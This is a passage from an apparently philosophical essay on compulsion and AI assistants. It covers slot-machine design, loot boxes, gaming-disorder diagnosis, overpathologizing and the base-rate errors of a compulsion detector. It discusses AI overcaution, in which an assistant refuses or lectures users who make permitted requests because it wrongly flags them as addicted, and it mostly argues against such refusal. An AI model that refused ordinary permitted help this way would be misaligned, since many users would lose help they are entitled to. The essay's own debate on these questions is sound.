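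Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is misleading. A platform could ask a sample of users how happy they were with the visit they had just finished, then compare their answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, the content is probably moreish and the platform should rely less on engagement. This method needs far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey, but it assumes people can judge a visit as soon as it ends. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council describe a more direct method, an experiment with Meta in which volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to the feedback they give.

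An assistant's developer could ask for ratings later. If the gambler praised a reply at one in the morning, the assistant could ask him at noon whether he was still glad of it, and the developer could train on the noon answer. This assumes that his judgement at noon counts for more, as the defender of endorsed desires believes.

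## Gambling machines, loot boxes and the diagnosis of gaming disorder

A recommender system can learn to keep people using it when they would rather leave, even if no engineer intended it. The makers of slot machines and some video games deliberately design their products to keep people playing. An assistant may have less reason to serve a desire if a company built a product to produce it. If so, it could have more reason to refuse to help the gambler play an online slot machine than to refuse to help him bet on the team he has followed since childhood.

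### How a compulsion loop works

A compulsion loop is a designed cycle of cue, action and uncertain reward that prompts the next round. On an online slot machine it runs like this:

1. A cue draws the player in, such as a notification offering free spins.
2. He presses a button, which takes a moment and almost no thought.
3. The reels spin for a few seconds and stop. He usually loses and sometimes wins, and he cannot tell beforehand which it will be.
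4. The result becomes the next cue. A win gives him credits to play with, a loss gives him something to win back, and the button is already flashing.

The unpredictable reward in the third step is a large part of what keeps the player playing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his successors found that animals respond most persistently when a reward comes after a varying number of responses. Suppose a machine paid out on exactly every sixth spin. A player who had just won would know that the next five spins would lose, and could leave. If each spin instead has a one-in-six chance of winning, the next spin is always as likely to win as the last, so he never reaches an obvious place to stop. He also can't conclude from a bad run that the machine has stopped paying, because ten spins in a row will all lose about 16% of the time.

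The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many heavy players told her they were no longer playing to win. They wanted to stay in "the machine zone", a state in which they forgot time, their worries and other people, and they valued winnings mainly because winnings bought more play. The industry also measured its success by playing time, which it called "time on device". Playing gave these people relief, so they weren't simply craving something that did nothing for them. But Schüll spoke mostly to heavy players, and occasional casino visitors may want something quite different.

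Companies have a financial reason to keep such players. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* cites an estimate that problem gamblers provide 24.1% of the revenue from government-sponsored gambling in Ontario, and a larger share of the revenue from electronic machines.

### Losses that sound like wins

Older slot machines had three reels and usually one line on which matching symbols paid out. Newer ones let a player bet on 20 or more lines at once, which makes possible what researchers call a loss disguised as a win. In an example from *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win.

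Players tend to bet on the maximum number of lines, and those who do get more disguised losses than real wins. Suppose a hypothetical 100 spins produce 12 real wins, 18 disguised losses and 70 ordinary losses. The player comes out ahead on 12 spins but hears winning sounds on 30.

Many players respond to the sounds. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* describes an experiment in which Dixon and colleagues measured changes in how well novices' skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. Disguised losses aroused the novices as much as real wins and more than ordinary losses.

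Players usually pause longer after a win than after a loss before they spin again, so the pause gives some indication of how they have taken a result. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) found that when a simulator played a negative sound after disguised losses, players' pauses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, even though the money had not changed. At least part of the appeal of disguised losses therefore comes from how the machine presents them, and a designer could remove that part without changing the odds.

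### Almost winning

Slot machines also produce near-misses, in which the winning symbol stops just above or below the line. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes how pleasant near-misses are from how much they make people want to keep playing.

The experiment used a simple machine with two reels, each showing the same six pictures. The player chose a picture on the left reel on some spins, and the computer chose it on others. The right reel then spun, and the player won 50p if it stopped with the chosen picture on the line. This happened on one spin in six. On two in six the picture stopped one place away, which was a near-miss, and on the other three it stopped further away, which was a full miss. Neither kind of miss paid anything.

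Forty healthy volunteers rated how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to keep playing. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near-misses pleased them less than full misses but made them keener to continue. When the computer had chosen, near-misses did not make them keener. Most of the effect came from spins on which the picture passed through the line and stopped just beyond it.

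Brain scans of a second group of 15 people showed that the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, which also responded to wins, were more active after near-misses than after full misses. This was true whether or not the player had chosen the picture.

The ratings look like a small case of "wanting" without "liking". Clark and colleagues thought a mistaken belief might also be at work. In target practice, someone who keeps just missing is probably improving and has good reason to try again. A near-miss on a slot machine doesn't predict the next spin, but a player who picked the symbol himself may feel that he is improving, which would explain why the choice mattered. If so, an assistant could help by telling him that near-misses don't make a win more likely, though this probably wouldn't remove a craving that doesn't depend on what he believes.

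These volunteers had no gambling problems and reported only what they wanted to do. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research that measured how long people kept playing. People played longer when about 30% of spins were near-misses than when 15% or 45% were. Near-misses may also distort people's memory of a session. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found two studies in which players who had near-misses reported significantly more wins.

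### What a loot box costs

A loot box is a video-game item, often paid for, whose contents depend on chance. The player may buy it with real money, either directly or through a virtual currency. He opens it, usually after a suspenseful animation, and finds an outfit, a weapon or a footballer for his team. If it isn't what he wanted, he can buy another box.

Suppose a box costs £2 and has a chance *p* = 1% of containing the item he wants. He will need 1/*p* = 100 boxes on average, which cost £200. His chance of still not having the item after *n* boxes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

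| Boxes opened | Money spent | Chance of still not having the item |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £100 | 60.5% |
| 69 | £138 | 50.0% |
| 100 | £200 | 36.6% |
| 200 | £400 | 13.4% |
| 300 | £600 | 4.9% |

Half of the players who keep going will have the item after spending £138, but about one in twenty still won't have it after spending £600. A player who thinks "1%" means that 100 boxes will be enough has a more than one-in-three chance of being disappointed. Past boxes don't improve his odds, so after spending £200 without success, he should expect to spend another £200.

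Some games guarantee the item after a certain number of failures. If the 90th box always contained it, the average cost would fall to about £119 and nobody would pay more than £180. This protects unlucky players, but it also gives them a reason to continue. A player who has opened 80 boxes without getting the item needs at most ten more, which would cost about £19 on average. Someone who would never have agreed to pay £119 for the item may find it hard to resist spending another £19.

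### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Problem gambling severity and loot box spending shared about 5.4% of their variation. For other in-game purchases, where buyers know what they are getting, the figure was 0.4%. This contrast suggests that chance matters, and that the link is not just due to problem gamblers spending more freely in games.

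Respondents to the earlier survey knew what it was about, and people with strong feelings about loot boxes might have been more likely to answer. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who had not signed up for a study of loot boxes and did not know its purpose. The figure was 5.1%, almost the same as before. Two later meta-analyses of the available surveys, by Garea and colleagues in 2021 and Spicer and colleagues in 2022, found correlations a little above 0.25, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. *Loot box engagement*, a scoping review, also found a link with problematic gaming in six of the eight studies that looked for one.

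The link between loot boxes and problem gambling is well established, but its cause is not. Loot boxes might lead people into problem gambling. *Adolescents and loot boxes* describes one route, in which people repeatedly exposed to the excitement of gambling come to expect and need it. Or people who already have gambling problems might find loot boxes especially attractive. A trait such as impulsivity could also encourage both. For this reason, Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, measured impulsivity as well as 17 forms of gambling in their survey of 3,549 people aged 16 to 24. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the loot boxes or the gambling came first.

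Following people over time helps somewhat. In *The gamblers of the future?* (2023), Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark found that young adults who did not gamble were more likely to have started six months later if they had spent money on loot boxes. That fits the first explanation, but people already drawn to gambling might try loot boxes first because loot boxes are easier to get.

The direction of causation matters less to an assistant than to a legislator. If the self-excluded gambler asked which football game had the best card packs, the assistant would have reason under either explanation to mention that the packs work much like the bets he is trying to avoid.

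### What the law allows

British law does not treat loot boxes as gambling. According to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), a press release from the UK culture department, the previous government reached this conclusion in 2022, when it found an association with gambling harms but no proof that loot boxes caused them. The industry then issued its own guidance. In new research for the department, 45% of nearly 2,500 children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes, and a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of them. The government wants children to have access only with a parent's informed permission. In December 2026 it agreed a four-point plan with the industry, covering age checks, awareness of risk, clearer information and monitoring. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, reports that ministers will consider legislation if progress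 is too slow.

The European Commission proposed stricter rules in its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, though the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on a text. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the draft would stop companies selling loot boxes to under-18s in games directed at minors, or wherever a company is reasonably certain that a player is a minor. Adults could still buy them, but games would have to disclose the odds, show prices in real money and let players switch the boxes off. Adults could also switch off engagement streaks and notifications they had not triggered.

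Industry groups call the draft unworkable and say that in practice it would treat every game with an age rating below 18 as a children's game. For adults, though, the off switch is a modest form of advance commitment. An unwilling player can use it to remove the temptation without restricting willing players, provided he can't turn loot boxes back on the moment he wants one.

Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law, but the researcher Leon Xiao later found that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold random rewards. Brazil passed a law in 2025, in force since March 2026, that bans loot boxes in games aimed at children or likely to attract them. Since 2024, Australia has instead required games with paid loot boxes to be rated at least M, an advisory rating for games considered unsuitable for children under 15.

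### When gaming counts as a disorder

A person can be hooked on a game without any element of gambling. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, the classification of diseases that came into effect in 2022, includes gaming disorder and requires three features:

- impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play and when to stop
- giving gaming more and more priority, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
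- continuing to play, or playing more, despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significantly impair the person's life, for example at home or at work, and should normally have lasted about 12 months.

The diagnostic criteria for gaming disorder do not include a wish to stop. A student who has failed his exams, lost his girlfriend and cannot get through a morning without playing may meet every requirement and still be delighted with his game, much like Frankfurt's willing addict. Another student may play for three hours a week, hate himself for it and long to lose interest. He does not have the disorder, even though he rejects his desire to play.

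In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association took a different approach in the DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders. It listed internet gaming disorder as a condition needing further study and proposed nine criteria, of which a person must meet at least five within a year:

- preoccupation with games
- withdrawal symptoms
- a need to play for longer and longer
- failed attempts to control playing
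- loss of interest in other hobbies
- continued heavy play despite knowing about the problems it causes
- lying about how much one plays
- playing to escape low moods
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk.

Of these criteria, failed attempts at control are the closest to an unwilling addict's struggle. But 93 of the 256 combinations of five or more criteria do not include that one. Unlike the ICD-11, the DSM-5 proposal also does not strictly require either loss of control or continued use despite harm, since 29 combinations include neither failed attempts at control nor continued play despite known problems.

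Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder vary widely, and researchers still dispute whether it should be a diagnosis. In 2017 Andrew Przybylski and colleagues applied the proposed DSM-5 criteria to large samples in four countries and estimated that between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might qualify. Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Global prevalence of gaming disorder*, pooled 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated a prevalence of 3.05%. When they kept only studies with more rigorous sampling, the estimate fell to 1.96%, with a margin of error from about 0.2% to 17%. The choice of questionnaire accounted for 77% of the variation between studies.

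Even the higher averages are small compared with the share of people who want to restrain themselves. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, most people who were offered a limit-setting tool used it. An assistant that waited for a diagnosis before taking a disavowal seriously would ignore nearly all of these people. It would also be a mistake to treat a diagnosis as a disavowal. The delighted student needs to hear about the harm, but he has not asked anyone to keep him from his game.

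### Addictive design in court

In 2026 courts and regulators considered whether social media companies were responsible for similar loops in their apps. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds and autoplay. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal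 that verdict too.

In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement ended the trial before its jury decided whether the claims were true.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the spring verdicts rest on an idea of addiction that experts reject, and that lawyers had relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The second objection has some force because an endless feed of dull posts would not keep anyone scrolling, so jurors cannot easily separate the harm done by scrolling from the harm done by the posts. A slot machine is a simpler case, since it has hardly any content apart from the repeated cycle of play.

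European regulators have targeted design more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission thinks TikTok feeds the urge to keep scrolling by constantly "rewarding" users with new content, and puts them into an "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform categorically false, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook.

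In November the Commission turned to how TikTok chooses videos. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want the company to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok denies these findings too. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told reporters no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before. If the Commission confirms its view, a European regulator will have required a company to put what people say they want ahead of how long they watch. As with the survey of Twitter users, what people say they want may not reveal which wants they endorse.

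### Whose desire is it?

Critics of such products can argue that a designed desire is not really the user's own. A company worked out which sounds and near-misses would make people want one more spin, and it profits when they do. The gambler did not come to want it by thinking about his life. An assistant that finds him a slot machine would be serving the company's plan for him more than any plan of his own.

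The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied a related argument to whole economies in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that if producers create the wants they satisfy, satisfying those wants cannot be very urgent. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this did not follow. Hardly anyone would want novels or symphonies if nobody had ever produced them, but the desire for them is still important. Bakers also create desires on purpose when they hope that the smell will bring people in and that one slice will lead to another, and nobody thinks an assistant should hesitate to direct someone to a bakery.

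Hayek's reply defeats the simple version of the argument, because very few desires would be a person's own if other people could have no part in producing them. But the critic can instead look at how the company produced the desire. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if he had paid attention to that process. Someone who learns that the baker uses extra butter will probably still want the cake, but a player may feel cheated when he learns that the machine plays a winning tune after he has lost money.

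A desire can pass Christman's test even when a company has designed a product to encourage it. A woman may know that her language app uses streaks to bring her back every day and be grateful, because she wants to learn Portuguese. Some slot players understand near-misses and enjoy them anyway. A desire can also fail the test when no company encouraged it, as when the gambler learned to bet from his father and wishes he had not.

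The test also has a practical weakness, because people can resent a method and be glad of the result. A man whose parents bribed him to practise the piano may think they were wrong to do so and still love playing. If the assistant treated his wish for sheet music as suspect, it would be penalising him for his parents' methods.

So a product's design gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, and sometimes to explain, but is not by itself a reason to refuse. If the gambler asks at noon about a slot game he has been playing, the assistant can tell him that many of the "wins" he remembers were probably losses, and suggest he compare his deposits with his withdrawals. If he laughs and says he plays for the noise, the design has misled him very little. If he is angry, he has a new reason to want to stop, and the assistant has learned something about his desire to play that it could not have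 learned from watching him.

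## Telling a compulsion from a strong preference

A keen golfer gives up whole weekends to the course, spends heavily on clubs and fees, and gets restless after a fortnight without a game. *Disordered gambling* uses golfers to illustrate a worry about behavioural addiction, meaning addiction to an activity instead of a substance. The worry is that if devotion and addiction look alike from outside, doctors may start treating people for their hobbies. Golfers rarely ask for help to stop playing, which is one reason not to worry about them, though some researchers would call a golfer addicted if he had lost his job or his family because of golf.

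Overpathologizing means treating behaviour as a disorder when it is ordinary, intense or merely disapproved of. An assistant would do this if the golfer asked for his fourth tee time of the week and it gave him a helpline number. He wants to play and is happy to want it, so he has no conflict for the assistant to protect him from.

### How to make an addiction

Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, argued that the usual research methods could produce an unlimited list of new addictions. Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, a later chapter that Billieux co-wrote, describe the procedure in three steps:

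1. Researchers notice that some people do something a great deal, perhaps with signs of lost control, and assume that it is an addiction.
2. They take the criteria for substance addiction and write a questionnaire that replaces the drug with the activity.
3. They survey people and check whether high scorers share known risk factors for drug addiction. If so, they usually conclude that the activity needs clinical attention.

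The third step seems to be a weak test. Anxious or impulsive people may do many things to excess, so a link with anxiety would not show that any one of those things was an addiction.

Researchers have applied the criteria for drug addiction to other behaviors and proposed addictions to studying, tanning, being in love and using Tinder. For *Argentine tango*, Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013) surveyed dancers after observing one who seemed dependent on the dance. Some criteria change meaning when applied to a new behavior. Tolerance in a drug user means needing more of the drug for the same effect, but one account of mobile phone addiction counted the need to replace a phone with a newer model as tolerance. Flayelle and colleagues also describe a scale for addiction to mukbang, videos in which someone eats a huge meal on camera. Of the people who filled it in, 43.2% did not watch such videos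 daily, and another 41.9% watched for less than an hour a day.

### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues followed the same procedure, but as satire. They rewrote 37 statements from four questionnaires about Facebook and other social media so that they were about spending time with friends. One became "It happens that I spend time with friends instead of sleeping". They gave the statements to 807 people, recruited mainly through British universities.

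Satchell and colleagues' questionnaire on addiction to friends met the field's usual standards. People's scores were fairly stable over four weeks, and people with higher scores spent more time with friends and took more risks of some kinds. The researchers then applied a scoring rule from a widely cited Facebook addiction scale, which counts "neither agree nor disagree" as a symptom and classifies anyone with symptoms on more than half the items as an addict. The cutoff was therefore 19 symptoms. The average participant had about 22, and 69% of participants counted as addicted to their friends.

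A stricter rule, which required a symptom on every item, left five addicts, or 0.62%. That result gives some support to the psychologist Mark Griffiths, whose model of addiction many such questionnaires follow. The model has six components:

- salience, when the activity dominates a person's life and thoughts
- tolerance
- mood modification, when he uses the activity to change how he feels
- withdrawal
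- relapse
- conflict with other people or within himself.

Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, points out that the model requires all six components and that very few people have them all. Questionnaires with lower cut-offs inflate the number of people classed as addicted. A strict cut-off makes false positives rarer, but it can't show that the five people still classed as addicted to their friends have anything wrong with them.

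According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 when he posted satirical criteria for it. Other researchers later studied internet addiction seriously.

### A definition with exclusions

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, tried to start from harm instead of resemblance to drug use. They define a behavioural addiction as a repeated behaviour that causes significant harm or distress, impairs the person's ability to function, and persists for a significant time without the person reducing it. They exclude a behaviour if

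- an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better
- the impairment results from a wilful choice, as it may in high-level sport
- it is a long period of intense involvement that takes time from other things without causing significant impairment or distress
- it is a way of coping.

Griffiths objected that if doctors applied these exclusions to drug users, hardly any would count as addicted. People usually choose their first drinks, and many drink to cope or because they are depressed.

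*Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0* (2017), a reply by Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and others, narrowed the exclusion for coping in response to criticism, so that it covers only temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. A man who gambles to cope for three weeks after a funeral would still be excluded, but he might not be if he were still doing it ten years later. The reply kept the exclusion for wilful choice, on the grounds that people may begin willingly but no longer choose once they have lost control.

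That exclusion keeps a mountaineer who has lost fingers and a marriage to climbing from being classed as an addict. It is also the hardest to apply, because an observer must already know whether she is choosing to climb, which is what the definition was meant to settle. The experiments in which crack users gave up a dose for $5 make it harder still, since people with a serious addiction can evidently choose in some circumstances. The requirement of impairment is more useful to an assistant. If someone's gaming, golf or tango causes no damage or distress, the assistant doesn't need to consider whether it is an addiction.

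### The dispute over gaming disorder

The same disagreement arose over gaming. In 2017 the games researcher Espen Aarseth and more than twenty other scholars published an open letter opposing the World Health Organization's plan to include gaming disorder, defined mainly by impaired control and harm, in the ICD-11. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for substance use and gambling, and that experts disagreed about the symptoms. They feared that a moral panic about games would lead doctors to treat children who merely played a lot, and that stigma would harm healthy players. Nielsen, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) added in *Video game addiction* that it was unclear whether problem gaming was a new disorder or an expression of other mental conditions.

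*Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reports that most psychiatrists and psychologists who worked with patients supported the diagnosis, while its opponents came mainly from media psychology. The clinicians were seeing more people who wanted treatment for gaming. Vladimir Poznyak of the WHO, quoted in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, expected the new category to help such people get an appropriate diagnosis and treatment. Supporters also argued, according to *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder*, that defining a disorder need not affect most people who play. Billieux, though worried about overpathologizing, joined a reply to the open letter that defended the diagnosis on this basis, stressing that doctors should insist on functional impairment.

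The WHO's member states adopted the ICD-11, which includes gaming disorder, in 2019. The games industry objected, and its American trade body claimed that research proved games were not addictive. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but scholars raised better objections, and later research has not answered all of them. An international panel of experts judged loss of control and continued play despite harm to be good signs of the disorder, and tolerance and playing to escape low moods to be poor ones. Brain studies have found similarities with gambling and substance disorders. But Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore which concluded that gaming problems were better understood as a consequence of other conditions, especially mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

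They also report that in one study the diagnosis had changed a year later for 60.4% of the people with gaming disorder, perhaps because many of the cases were mild. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a 2026 review that favours a common approach to addictions, acknowledges that the field lacks rigorous long-term data on how stable these conditions are and how much they impair people. If an assistant records that a student is addicted to a game, that record might well be wrong a year later.

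My reading of the evidence would be out of place in a clinic, where the doctor can examine the patient.

A doctor also sees mostly people who have come for help, or whose families have sent them. An assistant hears from everyone who plays, so the critics' fear of false alarms applies even more to it.

### High engagement

John Charlton and Ian Danforth offered a way to tell keen players from addicted ones. Earlier studies of computer use had applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, and found two groups. Researchers called the first group engagement, and it consisted of tolerance, euphoria and preoccupation. They called the second addiction, and it included conflict, withdrawal, relapse and lost opportunities. In 2007 Charlton and Danforth found much the same division among online gamers.

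Later researchers call the signs of addiction "core" criteria and the signs of engagement "peripheral" ones. For example, *Gaming addiction, problematic gaming and engaged gaming* classifies a player as addicted if he meets all four core criteria (relapse, withdrawal, conflict and problems), and as engaged if he meets all three peripheral criteria but no more than one core criterion. The older approach gave every criterion equal weight, so the engaged player's enthusiasm would have counted towards a diagnosis.

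Playing time alone is an unreliable sign of compulsion. Charlton and Danforth's addicted players did spend about twice as many hours a week on games as the highly engaged ones, according to *Predicting Video Game Addiction Through the Dimensions of Consumer Video Game Engagement*. But in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, Ballou and Van Rooij (2021) surveyed 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers, who played for 23 hours a week on average, and found no meaningful relationship between hours and well-being. Signs of dysregulated gaming, however, were associated with lower well-being in all 972 versions of their analysis. These findings are compatible, because addicted players may tend to play longer even though many people who play just as long are fine.

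The division between core and peripheral criteria is imperfect. In Ballou and Van Rooij's survey, the item that best predicted low well-being was playing to escape problems, which they had classed as peripheral. They suspect that this item reflects the problems themselves, however the player responds to them. Griffiths objects separately that removing tolerance and withdrawal from the criteria could make it easier to label leisure activities as addictions. That depends on how many of the remaining criteria a person must meet.

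An assistant can easily see that a man asks about football every day and stays up late to do it, but these signs of engagement don't establish a compulsion. It usually won't know that he has tried to stop four times, or that he and his wife argue about the rent, unless he mentions it.

### People who wrongly think they are addicted

People's own reports of addiction can also mislead. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American adults who used Instagram whether they felt addicted to it, and separately assessed their symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Some people who believe they are addicted to pornography may be making a similar mistake.

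Anderson and Wood suspected that people had picked up the word "addiction" from the news. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". The count is consistent with their suspicion but can't show that the articles changed anyone's mind.

They tested the effect of the belief more directly with 824 other Instagram users. Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) explains that one randomly chosen group first read language from a US Surgeon General's warning that their use might be addictive, and reflected on it. The other group answered questions about their use before seeing any of this. People who had thought about addiction felt less in control of their use, blamed themselves more, and wanted more strongly to cut down.

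The experiment measured how much control people felt they had, and their actual control may not have changed. But Holton and Berridge argued that people make less effort to resist when they expect to fail, so a false belief in one's own addiction could become partly true. Reading a short text about addiction also increased people's wish to cut down, which raises another problem for an assistant. If it told a user he seemed addicted and then took his wish to stop as confirmation, it would be relying on evidence it had helped to create.

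The 18% may have been less wrong than they look. Only 5% substantially agreed that they were addicted, and many of the rest may have meant only that they used Instagram more than they would like. That can be true of someone with no symptoms of addiction, as the experiment with phone limits suggests. The 2% also depends on the cut-off for a symptom questionnaire, which researchers can dispute. The 380 users were 44 years old on average, while in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón reports very serious cases in clinics, including children who are failing at school.

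When a user says "I can't stop", he is making a claim about his abilities, which may be false. He is usually also saying that he doesn't want to have the desire, and he may be sincere about that even if he is able to stop. Someone who could stop if he tried may still want help with trying.

### Two per cent of a million

Suppose an assistant has a million users, 2% of whom use some product compulsively. The assistant's developer builds a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the compulsive users and 90% of the others. The results would be as follows.

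| | Compulsive | Not compulsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged user is compulsive is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

Fewer than one in six flagged users is compulsive, although the detector is right 90% of the time, because non-compulsive users outnumber compulsive ones by 49 to 1. A 10% error rate in the larger group produces far more flags than a 90% success rate in the smaller one. Among a million users, even a detector that was right 99% of the time would flag 19,800 people correctly and 9,800 wrongly.

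No real detector is likely to do so well, partly because there may be no sharp line between a compulsion and a strong preference. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, which draws on four surveys of German adolescents, treats the symptoms as a matter of degree. The developer would have to choose a cut-off, and a lower one would miss fewer compulsive users but raise more false alarms.

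### What each mistake costs

The 90% detector wrongly flags about 5.4 people for every compulsive user it correctly flags. If the assistant's response to a flag is to do at least as much good as harm overall, its average benefit to a compulsive user must be at least 5.4 times its average harm to someone who is not compulsive.

Refusal will rarely meet that standard. The 98,000 lose something they wanted and were entitled to, and they can't easily show that they aren't addicted, since an addicted person might also deny it. Refusal helps the 18,000 less than it seems to, because many will get the same thing elsewhere, although the delay will help some.

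Asking does much less harm. The assistant could say, "Do you want just the fixtures, or would you like help keeping to a limit tonight?" Someone who only wants the fixtures loses a few seconds. The answers also improve on the detector. If 60% of the compulsive users and 5% of the others asked for help with a limit, that would be 10,800 compulsive users and 4,900 others, so more than two-thirds of those asking would be compulsive. The 4,900 would hardly count as mistakes, since they asked for the help.

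Asking the user can also reveal a problem that the detector has misclassified. Flayelle and colleagues describe a young woman who seemed addicted to her mobile phone. She was repeatedly calling her boyfriend for reassurance when she was distressed, so treatment aimed at her phone use would not have addressed the problem. But people can lie when asked, and even a question that takes a few seconds to answer becomes nagging if it is repeated over several days. The assistant should remember the answer and not raise the subject again for a while.

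Mentioning help is the least intrusive option, since the user can ignore a line at the end of a reply. It probably does little good for most people who see it, but it is unobtrusive enough to show to everyone who asks about betting, including compulsive users whom the detector missed. The wording matters, given what Anderson and Wood found. Telling 98,000 people that they show signs of addiction could make many of them feel less able to control something they control quite well. The assistant can avoid suggesting that they are addicted by saying "If you ever want to cut down, I can help."

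The detector's flag is more likely to be right about a gambler who has barred himself from licensed sites and said he wants to stop than about a user picked out of a million. If half of the people who do both are compulsive, the flag would be right 90% of the time. The assistant should also give weight to his wish to stop whether or not he is compulsive. A chess player with an exam in the morning might ask an assistant not to start a game with him after midnight, and it should keep to that even though he isn't compulsive.

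## When shame produces the disavowal: conversion therapy and unwanted desire

An assistant can respect the chess player's wish not to start a game after midnight without asking where that wish came from. Suppose instead that a young man grew up in a church that taught him to despise his attraction to men. He wants to be with a man and also wants to keep away from men, and he wants the desire to keep away to be the one he acts on. He asks an assistant to help him suppress the attraction.

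His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's. An assistant that always deferred to second-order volitions would therefore help him, just as it would help the gambler not to bet. Many people who would welcome such help for the gambler would be appalled by it for this man, and they need a reason for treating the two differently.

Serving the young man's choice would not avoid the problem, because his request agrees with his disavowal. The gambler's request at one in the morning conflicts with what he said earlier, so in his case it matters which one the assistant follows.

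### Whether he sees a loss

In "Free Agency", Watson compared two men who reject sex. One thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no value in acting on them, so he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. The other is celibate because he has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. He sees some value in sex, so he thinks he is giving something up, even if the loss is small beside the gain.

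An assistant could ask the young man about this. If he says he would have liked to share a home with someone but his faith matters more, he has at least weighed the two. If he can't name anything good about loving a man, he may never have let himself consider it.

But people can be right to see no loss. Watson also describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and nobody would tell her to look for the good in it. To decide whether the young man has overlooked something, the assistant needs a view about whether love between men is worth having, and it can't get that view from his second-order volition.

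### A diagnosis for people who wanted to change

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its manual in 1952, and its trustees voted to remove it in December 1973. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who helped bring about the change, drafted a compromise that kept a narrower category, sexual orientation disturbance, for people whose attraction to their own sex troubled them or who wanted to change it.

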